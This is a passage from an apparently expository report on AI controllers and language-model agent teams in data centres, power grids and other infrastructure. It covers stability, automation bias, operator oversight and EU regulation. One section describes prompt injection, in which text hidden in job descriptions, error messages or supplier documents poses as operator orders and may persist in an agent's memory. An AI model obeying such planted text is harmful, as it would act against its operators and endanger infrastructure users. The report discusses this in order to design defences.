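Suppose a disturbance shrinks at rate γ while either setting is in use. The two settings deal with different combinations of errors, so a state that is nearly settled under one may be far from settled under the other. A switch can therefore increase the disturbance, as the new setting measures it, by a factor of up to ν. If the controller waits for a time T between switches, the disturbance is sure to shrink overall if

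ν · e^(−γT) < 1, which means T > ln ν / γ

In the simulated example, γ is 0.609 per second and ν is 2.2, so the controller should wait at least 1.3 seconds. If it waits four seconds, each cycle reduces the disturbance to at most 19% of its previous size. If it waits 0.4 seconds, the disturbance could grow by 72% per cycle. Instability appeared in the simulations at close to the predicted waiting time.

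Delay makes the problem worse, because the controller responds to a state that has already changed. With a delay d, the condition becomes T > ln ν / (γ − βd), where β measures the system's sensitivity to delay. In the example β is 2.5, so a 0.1-second delay raises the minimum wait from 1.3 to 2.2 seconds. A controller that also adjusts its own parameters must wait even longer. These conditions are conservative, so a system that fails them may still be stable.

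A data centre works on a much slower timescale, but delay can have a similar effect there. Suppose that in each round the California controller moves 10 MW of work away if the site's load is above 20 MW, and brings 10 MW back if it is below. With current readings, the load alternates between 24 and 14 MW. If the readings are one round old, the load runs 24, 14, 4, 14, 24, 34 and back to 24 MW, so it peaks 10 MW above its level when the emergency began.

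One simple remedy is for the controller to wait a round after each change, so that it sees the result before acting again. Another is to use separate thresholds, for example by moving work away when the load is above 20 MW and bringing it back only when the load is below 10 MW. With both in place, the load in this example falls to 14 MW and stays there. Eslami and Yu prove that a suitable gap between thresholds enforces a minimum time between switches.

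The agent team in DCcluster-Opt might need rules like these. Its analyst receives a summary after every cycle, but it may come too early to show how the latest decision turned out. Eslami and Yu add that when different agents control the delays, the switching and the adjustments, no agent can check the stability condition on its own. Their analysis covers a single agent and assumes it understands its instructions perfectly.

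### Mistakes and attacks in ordinary language

Real instructions are often ambiguous. For example, "Put the grid first until the emergency is over" doesn't specify whether urgent jobs can wait an hour or a day, or who decides when the emergency is over. It also doesn't specify whether the controller should help the grid by cutting the site's consumption or by starting the diesel generators, which would add to pollution. People on the same shift might agree on the answers without discussing them, but a language model may interpret the instruction differently each time.

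A careless remark can mislead a model too. In one of Østensen and colleagues' examples, the air was at 25°C and the user wanted to keep it at 28°C. The user told the model that an earlier controller had "done a good job", but that controller's records showed the fan always on and the heater always off. The model recommended running the heater at half power and keeping the fan on, even though it noted that the fan would work against the heating.

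Other people may deliberately mislead the model. Conventional software treats commands and data differently, but a language model receives both as text. A job description, an error message or a document from a supplier could contain words that look like an order from the operator, and the model might follow them. Foster points out that ordinary security measures may not detect this, because nobody has broken into the system or gained extra permissions. If an agent saves the text in its memory, the text can affect decisions long afterwards.

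The RL scheduler can't receive written orders, but false readings can still cause it to make bad decisions. In Guillen-Perez and colleagues' design, the analyst receives text from two other agents, so the designers would have to trace each piece of that text to its original source. They would also have to answer Foster's question of whether an observation may change the agent's goal or only its beliefs about how to achieve it. A cautious design would accept new goals only from a separate channel that verifies the operator's identity, and would keep free text from users out of the prompt where possible. Permissions enforced in ordinary code limit the damage if someone manipulates the model anyway.

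### From a sentence to a tested limit

Ambiguity does less harm if somebody resolves it before the controller acts. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) proposes using a language model to translate an operator's request into explicit objectives and limits, then using ordinary software to check them. One of its examples is a request to prepare a site for expected stress on the grid at 18:00.

*From Intent to Infrastructure* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for wireless networks. In its example, an engineer requests six drones to search for earthquake survivors and relay video, and adds that sensing takes priority if the two tasks conflict. The software turns this preference into a number, 0.7, that divides time between sensing and communication. The engineer can see that number and object to it. The software checks the limits before sending commands. Once the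 drones are flying, conventional controllers make adjustments within milliseconds, and the language model helps only with slower changes. A new mission objective restarts the whole process, which takes minutes.

For the data centre, the translated instruction might look like this invented example:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | "Help the California grid this evening, even if it costs us some carbon" |
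| Limit | California load at most 20 MW, 18:00–20:00 |
| Permitted measures | Move or defer jobs. No diesel generators |
| Late tasks | At most 3%, and none marked urgent |
| Version | 15, replaces 14 |
| Simulation | Highest load 19.2 MW, late tasks 2.1% |
| Approval | R. Silva and L. Ortega, 17:52 |
| Expiry | 20:00, then a gradual return to version 14 |

A version number for the controller's instructions lets an auditor match each decision to the instructions in force at the time. It also lets the operator return to a known version if the new one works badly.

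Simulating the change first can reveal a bad translation as well as a bad plan. Li, Wang and colleagues cite an Equinix data centre in Singapore, where someone misconfigured the chilled-water system during a planned upgrade in October 2023. The site overheated and banking services failed. DCcluster-Opt can simulate a day in a few seconds, so the operator would have time for several attempts before 18:00.

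A second person may notice a wrong number or an unintended meaning if they compare the translated limits with the original request instead of just approving a summary. Microsoft's system for cloud networks already combines approval by several people with permissions that expire. For a grid emergency, the company could let one person tighten a power limit but require two to relax it, so a missing colleague doesn't delay the safer action.

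An expiry time prevents an emergency instruction from staying in force because everyone forgot about it, but the controller's goal changes again when the instruction expires. If the site cuts its load from 24 to 20 MW for two hours by deferring jobs, it postpones 8 MWh of work. Running all of that work in the following hour would raise the load to 32 MW, just as the grid is recovering. The simulation should therefore continue past 20:00, and the controller should resume the deferred work gradually.

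The company could also write and test instructions for likely emergencies months ahead. At 17:30, the operator would then only need to fill in the site, the limit and the times. This has DCoPilot's main advantage, that the slow work is done before anyone needs the result. In an emergency that nobody foresaw, the operator could instead start with a simple power limit in ordinary code and leave the prompt unchanged until there is time to test a new one.

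## Whether operators can still understand the system and take over

An operator who has to impose a power limit in a hurry needs to know what the site is doing and how it will react. People learn this mostly by running a plant themselves, and automation takes that work away from them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate what they can and leave people the tasks nobody knew how to automate, such as taking over when something goes wrong. At that point the plant is behaving strangely, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has had little practice running it.

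An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Without practice, the experienced operator becomes more like the beginner, and may not know whether the fault or their own corrections are making the readings swing. Knowledge of the plant also fades if people rarely use it. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

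Operators also need a sense of the plant's current state, which takes time to build. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. The controller in DCcluster-Opt would make one or two rounds of decisions in that time.

Watching the automation is a poor substitute for running the plant. Even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep their attention, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person can't check its decisions in real time, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

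She also wrote that if operators have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and a pace they can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. Guillen-Perez and colleagues make a similar case for agents that work in stages and write in ordinary language, but they haven't tested whether an operator would still be reading the messages after six months without a problem.

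### Evidence from laboratories and nuclear simulators

Many later experiments support Bainbridge's argument. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the view that more automation improves results while it works, but leads people to do worse when it fails and they have to take over. They compare this pattern to felling trees, because taller trees fall farther.

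Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions twice, by how much the automation did and by how well people fared, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means the rankings were in the same order, and −1 means they were in opposite order.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
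|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures measure how consistent the pattern was, not how much worse people performed. The pattern was strongest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In those experiments, the correlation with performance after a takeover was −0.90, though the published figures imply that this came from only two experiments. The researchers' explanation is that choosing an action helps people stay aware of the situation. In DCcluster-Opt, the analyst and planner choose both the strategy and the destinations, so the operator would lose that benefit.

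The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions on licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure didn't appear. Wickens and colleagues reply that this wasn't a proper test, but accept that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators doing complex work.

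Tao (2021) also studied nuclear plants and got a result closer to that of the meta-analysis. Highly automated emergency procedures led to good performance and a lower workload, but operators were less aware of the situation.

Training might explain part of the disagreement, since licensed nuclear crews get far more of it than students in a laboratory. A data-centre company that expects its operators to do as well as the crews Jamieson and Skraaning studied would probably have to train them much more than it does now.

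### Sharing decisions with an AI assistant

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, want to give operators an active role instead of asking them to watch. The group includes researchers from grid companies, railways and an air traffic organisation, and belongs to AI4REALNET, a European research project. In their proposed designs, operators and AI divide the work like this:

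| System | What the AI does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines, such as rerouting power or changing a generator's output | Chooses an action and gives feedback on the advice |
| Railway | Suggests new speeds, routes or platforms after a disruption, and tests the dispatcher's ideas | Proposes solutions, and checks the AI's against facts it doesn't have |
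| Air traffic | Predicts when to split or merge sectors of airspace, and shows possible layouts on a map | Asks for explanations, then adjusts or approves a layout |

The dispatcher and the AI are supposed to learn from each other. Suppose a dispatcher wants to hold a freight train for four minutes. The AI simulates this and shows that two passenger trains would be late, so the dispatcher learns something about the network. The dispatcher holds the freight train anyway, because the passenger trains have time to catch up later, and the AI records the choice for its own training. The AI could also show dispatchers patterns in their past decisions, such as a habit of always delaying the same line.

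Tired operators may accept whatever the AI recommends. If the software treats every acceptance as approval, the AI will learn to repeat the same advice with more confidence, whether or not it is good.

For highly automated systems, Mussi and colleagues suggest making the operator a "director" who gives instructions to several agents. In DCcluster-Opt, the operator could take over part of the analyst's role by choosing between two or three strategies, and leave the planner to place the jobs. The operator would then make a real decision in each round without dealing with hundreds of jobs.

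Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that real examples of such systems are rare and there is little evidence on whether greater transparency improves operators' response times, workload or awareness. GridOptions, at the grid company TenneT, is one of the first AI tools in a grid control room. It checks for overloads up to 24 hours ahead and shows operators several ways to prevent them, with evidence for and against each, but the operators make every decision.

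*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025), a study with AI4REALNET funding, tested GridOptions on all eight of its users, who were senior operators. Everyone completed the 11 tasks, four of them without help, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Trust in the tool averaged 69. Three operators also rated its usability at 92 and the workload at zero. The researchers had chosen two of the three because they had done especially well on the tasks.

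These scores are good, but the study included only good advice, so it doesn't show whether the operators would have noticed bad advice. Operators also sometimes skipped the last step, opening a drawing of the substation to see exactly which switches to operate, because they already knew which ones. A new operator who copied this habit would be skipping a check.

CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the European Union's official summary of the project up to September 2025, describes 12 test scenarios, 62 performance measures, and methods for assessing workload and trust, but gives no results from operators.

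Other organizations are also starting to automate the choice of action. At DB InfraGO, which manages Germany's railway network, software could already detect conflicts between trains, but dispatchers relied on experience to resolve them. *DB InfraGO’s Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a pilot of a system to help them. The German Aerospace Center is developing a virtual partner that would let an air traffic controller work alone, according to its *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control*. This could ease staff shortages, but it would also remove a human partner who stays in practice and may notice a colleague's mistake.

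### Reading 86,400 words a day

Suppose each of the six agents in DCcluster-Opt writes 150 words in every 15-minute round. A day has 96 rounds, so the team produces

6 × 150 × 96 = 86,400 words,

which is about the length of a novel. At 240 words a minute, it would take six hours to read. One round's messages would take just under four minutes, so an operator could keep up with one team and have about 11 minutes of each round left for other work. An operator in charge of four teams would have to read all the time, with no chance to check whether anything in the messages was true.

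A 60-word summary of each round would reduce the day's reading to 24 minutes. The operator might read that the team had moved 42 jobs to the third site to cut carbon and that the plan had passed every check, but wouldn't learn that some of the moves saved only a tenth as much carbon as others, or that nobody had simulated the plan. Mussi and colleagues mention progressive disclosure, in which the operator starts with an overview and can open more detail. This mainly helps someone who already suspects a problem. They also envisage assistants that estimate an operator's stress and adjust the information to suit. An overloaded operator might welcome this, but would also be less likely to notice that something important was missing.

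Alerts could reduce the reading further by showing the operator a message only when something looks unusual. But serious faults are rare, so most alerts may be false. Suppose one of a month's 2,880 rounds contains a serious fault, and the software always detects it but also flags 1% of the sound rounds. The operator would get about 29 false alarms and one real one, and could easily start to dismiss them all. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, warn that a constant stream of alerts can slow operators down and lead them to misread important information.

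Alerts can also miss gradual failures. Bainbridge noted that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If a cooling pump is wearing out, for example, the controller may run it faster and keep the temperature normal, so a temperature alarm won't sound. An alarm on the pump's speed would catch this fault, but someone has to think to set it up beforehand.

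With sampling, the operator checks a few rounds thoroughly and ignores the rest. If the operator picks five of the day's 96 rounds at random, the chance of catching a fault that occurs in only one round is 5/96, or about 5%. Sampling works much better for recurring faults. If a fault affects 10% of rounds, the chance that at least one of 35 rounds checked over a week will contain it is

1 − 0.9³⁵ ≈ 97%.

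An operator could therefore review a sample of rounds to find the controller's recurring mistakes, and have software check every round for errors such as a miscopied digit.

Requiring a team of agents to pass a perfect check after every step also causes problems. Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes an experiment in which a team developed software for two weeks with little human involvement. Under this requirement, the agents got stuck in loops, and they made progress only once they could leave flaws to fix later. Fixing flaws later may be reasonable for unfinished software, but it can't undo a power cut at a hospital.

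Adomaitis also argues that the usual interface for supervising agents, a separate text window for each, doesn't show how one agent's work affects another's. He suggests borrowing from strategy games, which give players an overview of many moving units and let them zoom in where they are needed. The overview for a scheduler might be a map of the sites with their queues, spare capacity and incoming jobs. An operator could then see a queue building up at the third site without reading through the agents' text.

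### When the controller acts faster than people can respond

People may also be too slow to stop a decision they disagree with. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), short for "systematization of knowledge", reviews 226 sources on frontier AI and the security of critical infrastructure. Frontier AI here means large general-purpose models and the agents built on them. The paper describes a "speed-oversight gap", in which AI systems act faster than people can monitor, check and approve their decisions. Operators may then have control only in name.

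Thapa and colleagues recommend measuring the whole time from the start of a fault until it is contained. This includes confirming the alarm, working out what it means, getting approval, acting and checking that the action worked. A detector that responds in a second is little help if the rest takes half an hour. Their review shows how control could fail but not how often it does, and only 40 of the sources dealt with this part of the problem.

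For power grids, Mussi and colleagues use a figure called the last time to decide:

last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

Suppose an alarm sounds at 18:00 for an overloaded line that will disconnect itself at 18:20. Changing a generator's output takes 12 minutes, so the operator has to decide by 18:08. The operator spends two minutes confirming the alarm, four finding the cause and three getting approval, and is ready to act at 18:09, a minute too late, even though nobody was especially slow.

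The scheduler in DCcluster-Opt gives people more time, because it acts only every 15 minutes. But if a round contained 200 jobs, an operator would have 4.5 seconds to check each one. Bainbridge concluded that when a dangerous failure can develop within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and that nobody should build the plant if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

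How closely people need to supervise therefore depends on the decision. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four modes of oversight. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Mode | What people do | Suitable uses | Data-centre example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Set safety limits in advance, with no routine involvement | Actions too fast for people, such as balancing a grid within milliseconds | Switching to a spare cooling pump |
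| Human on the loop | Supervise, and override if necessary | Steady operation and predictive maintenance | Placing ordinary jobs |
| Human in the loop | Approve each action before it happens | Restoring service and other high-consequence decisions | Restarting a site after a power cut |
| Human in command | Set goals, limits and rules for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery | Deciding which users lose service first |

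A system can use several of these modes at once or switch between them. Sharma and Pursiainen based the modes on earlier research and technical standards and didn't test them on operators. Each mode that involves people has a weakness.

A supervisor on the loop has to keep a kind of watch that people can't sustain for more than about half an hour. Approval can become a habit, even though it looks safer. An operator who has to approve every round reviews 32 plans in an eight-hour shift. If one plan in 1,000 is dangerous, a dangerous one will come up about once every 31 shifts on average. It would be better to ask for approval only for a few serious decisions, so that each request is unusual enough to get attention. If the AI has been handling everything routine, the person in command during a crisis may know little about the system's current state.

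Laws increasingly require human oversight of such systems, but Mussi and colleagues consider it an open question how far people can actually provide it.

### Whether explanations help operators or stop them checking

An operator who reads the analyst's strategy in each round will know why the third site is filling up and can respond sooner if something goes wrong there. An agent that explains its decisions could also help train beginners, which an RL network can't do. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) notes that experienced grid operators have little time to train newcomers, and suggests that an AI assistant could propose alternatives and deepen newcomers' understanding of the simulation software.

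However, a clear explanation can make checking seem unnecessary, even if it doesn't give the real reason for the decision. People tend to rely too much on computers' recommendations, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Thapa and colleagues expect large AI models to make this worse, partly because their output is persuasive. Mussi and colleagues give the example of an operator who trusts an AI's recommendations in a grid emergency and neglects a manual step that would have relieved an overloaded line. The failure could then cascade into a widespread blackout.

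Some evidence suggests that explanations help less when automation does more. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that people performed better when they could see what the automation was doing to individual components. A further experiment didn't find this benefit for automation that carried out whole procedures, and the researchers advise caution in applying the transparency principle to automation that works like an agent. The team in DCcluster-Opt also carries out a whole procedure in every round. None of these experiments tested a team of language-model agents, and the result might be different for them because they can answer questions as well as display what they are doing.

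How well operators scrutinize a decision may depend largely on whether they think about it before reading the explanation. An operator who first reads that the third site has the cleanest electricity may check that figure and agree, while one who has already decided to send some of the jobs to the second site will notice the disagreement and have a reason to investigate. But deciding first takes time, so operators could do it for a few rounds a day but not for all 96. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer's help made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

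### Keeping operators in practice

The simplest of Bainbridge's remedies is to let operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. In a data centre, the operator could place the jobs in one round per shift, about 3% of all rounds, while software checked the plan as usual. Some operators may already want to take manual control. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual.

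Shadow operation is safer. The operator decides where to send the jobs without seeing the controller's plan, but only the controller's plan takes effect. The simulator then runs both plans and compares their costs, emissions and late tasks. If the operator does this for the five rounds they would have sampled anyway, the work serves as both practice and an audit. Before introducing a controller, a company could do the reverse and let people run the site while the controller makes plans that nobody carries out.

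Operators also need practice with bad advice. A trainer could change a carbon figure from 212 to 112 or supply readings that are an hour old, and see how many operators notice. This should happen in a simulator, because Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if someone made it fail more often on purpose. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but operators need a realistic one to practise fast reactions. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also have to learn general ways of diagnosing problems. Operators who have only practised following procedures may struggle when none fits.

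Finally, operators need something to switch to. In DCcluster-Opt, this could be the rule that sends jobs to the site with the lowest carbon intensity, so that nobody has to place hundreds of jobs by hand. Under this rule, only 1.32% of tasks finished late in the 30-day tests. But someone should test the switch regularly, because the rule might not include a site that the company added last year, or the operator on duty might not have permission to turn it on.

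A full rehearsal would also cover the rest of the response, in which Thapa and colleagues include isolating the faulty model, preserving evidence, contacting the supplier and keeping the service running. The company can time each step and compare the total with the deadline for deciding. If its staff take nine minutes but have only eight, it could let the duty operator act without a second approval or automate the first response.

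## What the rules require and how much authority agents have today

The European Union's AI Act is the main law there for companies that want to automate emergency responses. It binds both the companies that supply AI systems and those that use them. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. For infrastructure, this class covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. AI in railways and aircraft can also be high-risk, but under separate rules for regulated products.

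### Is an energy-saving scheduler a safety component?

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only optimises performance, makes a service more efficient or automates a task doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

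The scheduler in DCcluster-Opt would almost certainly fall outside this definition. Only one of its five simulated sites, the German one, is in the EU. The scheduler is designed to cut costs and emissions, and its worst known fault is finishing jobs late.

A regulator could still argue that a scheduler's failure endangers health and safety. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* notes that large AI sites draw tens to hundreds of megawatts, and that their demand can swing fast enough to threaten the stability of the grid. A faulty scheduler might contribute to a power cut by moving a large load all at once, or it might delay a hospital's computing job.

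The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) makes that argument harder to defend. Under the draft, a system is a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The draft therefore excludes software that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes from the high-risk class. The Commission accepts that a bad forecast could affect the grid's stability, but considers the link to any harm indirect.

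The European Commission's draft guidelines date from May 2026, before the change in the law, and are only advisory. Their general part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), leaves any authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance company Secure Privacy.

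The Commission also interprets the law to mean that an infrastructure controller is high-risk only if a national government has formally identified the company using it as a critical entity. Data-centre and cloud providers can be identified as critical entities, but not all of them will be. The table applies the amended law and the draft to several kinds of controller, assuming that the company using them has been identified.

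| Controller | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler that cuts cost and carbon | Almost certainly not | It only optimises |
| Cooling optimiser with separate protection against overheating | Probably not | A backup would prevent the harm |
| Cooling optimiser without a backup | Unclear | Its failure could ruin servers, but might not hurt anyone |
| Agents that repair overloads on a live grid | Probably | They prevent physical damage |
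| AI that controls a data centre's fire alarms | Yes | The Commission gives this as an example |

It is unclear whether the cooling optimiser without a backup is high-risk, because the main definition covers danger to property, but the exception that brings dangerous optimisers back into the high-risk class mentions only health and safety.

AI systems for power grids are harder to classify. The Commission's draft gives a system that detects grid anomalies to support decisions about stability or shutdowns as an example of high-risk AI, and one that detects grid anomalies for a human operator to check as an example that isn't high-risk. A company could describe the same product either way. The Commission also says that adding human involvement can't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, yet several of its classifications seem to depend on whether a person makes the final decision.

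Under the draft, the Commission would classify agents that contribute to one decision as a single system, so a supplier couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a controller into harmless-looking parts. In LC-Opt's proposed cooling team, for example, a maintenance agent watches the pumps for signs of failure. If that work directly protected people or equipment, the agent could be a safety component and put both itself and the control agent in the high-risk class. The designers could avoid this by making the maintenance agent a separate product, provided it really worked independently.

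### Logs, instructions and human oversight

The supplier of a high-risk system must design it to record events automatically throughout its life. Both the supplier and the company using it must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act has no detailed list for infrastructure. A log that began with the sensor agent's text might therefore be enough for a regulator, even if a reader couldn't tell from it that the agent had miscopied a digit.

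The supplier must also provide instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, its known risks and how to interpret its output. The instructions must describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". The controller therefore doesn't have to give a reason for each decision, and nobody has to test whether any reasons it gives are the real ones. A supplier could meet this duty as easily with a well-documented RL optimiser as with a team of agents. People affected by some other kinds of high-risk AI can demand an explanation of a decision, but the Act excludes infrastructure from this right.

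The duty of human oversight is more demanding. The people who supervise the system must be able to understand its limits, notice faults, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The supplier has to design for this and take account of automation bias. The company using the system must assign supervision to people with enough training and authority. These supervisors don't have to approve each action, so a controller may act by itself as long as someone can supervise it effectively. That could be difficult to demonstrate for a team of agents whose daily messages are as long as a novel.

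These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment, which took effect on 27 July according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the exclusion of pure optimisers also starts on 2 August 2028. If that is right, a company running a pure optimiser in infrastructure would have to rely on the new definition alone for the first eight months after the duties start.

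Under the grace period for systems already on the market, a supplier that sells at least one unit of a controller before the duties start can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This suits a machine with fixed software better than a team of agents whose main attraction is that operators can change it. Entering a new power limit probably wouldn't count as a significant design change, but replacing the planner's language model might. Rewriting the analyst's instructions is a case in between that the amendment doesn't settle.

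### Guidance and reporting in North America

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives advice on using AI in the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, known as operational technology. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in December 2025 with partners including the National Security Agency, the FBI, and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document is guidance and creates no legal duties.

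CISA and its partners warn that a model of an industrial process can drift, becoming less accurate over time. For example, a cooling model that learned from new pumps may predict badly once they wear out. The agencies also warn that AI can lead to safety processes being bypassed. They emphasise clear procedures for keeping people involved in decisions, and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance. A single learned optimiser needs this monitoring as much as a team of agents does.

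The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the continent's power grids, but its white paper on AI in real-time operations is not binding. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC describes a rush of research and new products while the grid is becoming more complex.

NERC's existing standards have more force. They already require grid companies to staff their main control-room positions with certified operators, so a company couldn't simply replace those people with agents. *AI in the Control Room*, from the training company HSI, points out that NERC didn't write its security standards for AI that keeps learning or that suppliers update often. Grid companies therefore have to decide for themselves who approves a new model and how to keep track of updates. A company that runs a team of agents would have to make the same decisions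 about every change to a prompt.

On 17 September 2026, New York State's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water companies to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. The order opened an inquiry and contained no findings about whether the utilities' systems were safe, although *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) calls it an audit. Utilities will also have to report twice a year, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026).

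The order requires the utilities to report but doesn't limit what their AI may do. They must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the regulator will compare with accepted frameworks for governing AI. The regulator's concerns, quoted in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, include hallucinations, configuration mistakes, cyberattacks and a lack of transparency.

New York's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set. A utility would therefore have to report an energy-saving optimiser that the EU would probably leave out of its high-risk class. The regulator would learn about more of the AI in use, although a long list could mix customer chatbots with software that operates switches. Most of the uses that Utility Dive mentions have little to do with controlling equipment. Utilities use AI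 to predict power cuts and electricity use, find spare capacity for large new customers, and analyse drone pictures of trees near power lines. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, also uses it for customer service and inspections.

### Five levels of authority

Lists like New York's would be more useful if they recorded how much each system may do without a person. An AI system can prepare studies, advise operators, act after someone approves, act within limits, or act alone.

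Two systems fall in the middle of this scale. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning that gives control-room staff real-time recommendations. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulcal, 2025) describes a framework for language-model agents, used at a particle accelerator in California to run experiments on the machine.

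| Authority | Example | What it may change | Team or single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares studies | Grid-study software at RTE, France, tested in 2026 | A simulated grid | Designed for a team of language-model agents |
| Advises | Decision support for ERCOT's operators, Texas, 2025 | Nothing | Various machine-learning tools |
| Acts after approval | Osprey, Advanced Light Source, California, 2025 | The accelerator's settings | Several language-model steps under one plan |
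| Acts within limits | Luo and colleagues' cooling controller, two commercial sites | Twelve cooling settings, every five minutes | One learned controller |
| Acts alone | Protective relays on power lines | Circuit breakers | No AI model |

The devices with the most authority are among the simplest. Engineers let a relay disconnect a power line without human approval because it does one job and they can test it thoroughly beforehand.

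None of the language-model systems in this comparison can change the settings of a live power grid, waterworks or data-centre plant on its own authority. Such a system may exist elsewhere, since companies don't always publish how they run their sites.

### Preparing grid studies at RTE

RTE runs France's high-voltage grid. For example, before taking a line out of service, its engineers simulate the grid to check that it could withstand a further fault. They have to collect data, choose assumptions, run the simulation and often start again with a new scenario. Picault and Goubet of RTE want language-model agents to take over much of this routine work. In July 2026 they set out seven requirements for such a system and described a first piece of software, pypowsybl-mcp.

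| Requirement | Progress so far |
|---|---|
| Work with different tools and data sources | Connects to one simulator, with others planned |
| Break a request into steps | A planning agent proposes the steps |
| Remember the study between steps | Keeps each user's network in memory |
| Handle very large results | Filters and groups them, with details on request |
| Leave a trail that people can audit | Can export the study as an ordinary program |
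| Match tools to the user's role | Discussed, but not yet solved |
| Keep experts in control | Users check the plan and each new round of actions |

An engineer might ask what would happen if a certain line failed. A planning agent breaks the request into steps and shows them to the engineer. After the engineer approves them, one or more executor agents load the network, remove the line, run the calculation and collect any limit violations. The software has 34 tools for this, grouped by tasks that engineers recognise.

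The export feature is especially useful to an auditor because it turns the study into a standalone Python program. A colleague can then repeat the calculation without a language model, which avoids most of the problems of replaying an agent's work. Running the program doesn't show whether the agent chose the right scenarios, but an expert can judge that by reading the code.

The filtering carries more risk. A study of a large grid produces too many results for a language model to read, so the software omits results that seem unimportant and groups others together. An engineer can still request the details, but must first suspect that something is missing.

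Picault and Goubet tested the system on standard model grids and on grids as large as RTE's own. It completed a multi-step study, but they report no success rates and plan proper measurements later. They also plan to test the tools without a language model, then the agents' whole workflow, and finally how useful RTE's engineers find it. The software isn't in operational use. Its mistakes would affect the real grid only if a person relied on a faulty study, which is also true of GridMind.

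RTE's designers cite the AI Act as a reason for keeping experts in control. But the Act requires oversight only for high-risk systems, and software that prepares studies would probably count as supportive rather than high-risk under the Commission's draft. The designers may therefore be asking for more oversight than the law requires.

### Acting after approval at a particle accelerator

The Advanced Light Source, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, sends electrons around a ring to produce X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations. It has control problems similar to a power grid's, with more than 10,000 channels for reading or changing the machine and a lot of knowledge that exists only in experts' heads. It isn't critical infrastructure in the same sense, because its failure would disrupt research rather than a whole society.

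In the published example, a user asked Osprey to study a set of magnets called insertion devices. The distance between the magnets, or gap, affects the X-rays, and the user wanted to know whether changing it also altered the size of the electron beam. Osprey dealt with the request in five steps:

1. It found the right control channels.
2. It looked up the largest and smallest gaps used over three days.
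3. It wrote a program to move the magnets from the largest gap to the smallest and back.
4. It ran the program on the accelerator and measured the beam.
5. It plotted the results.

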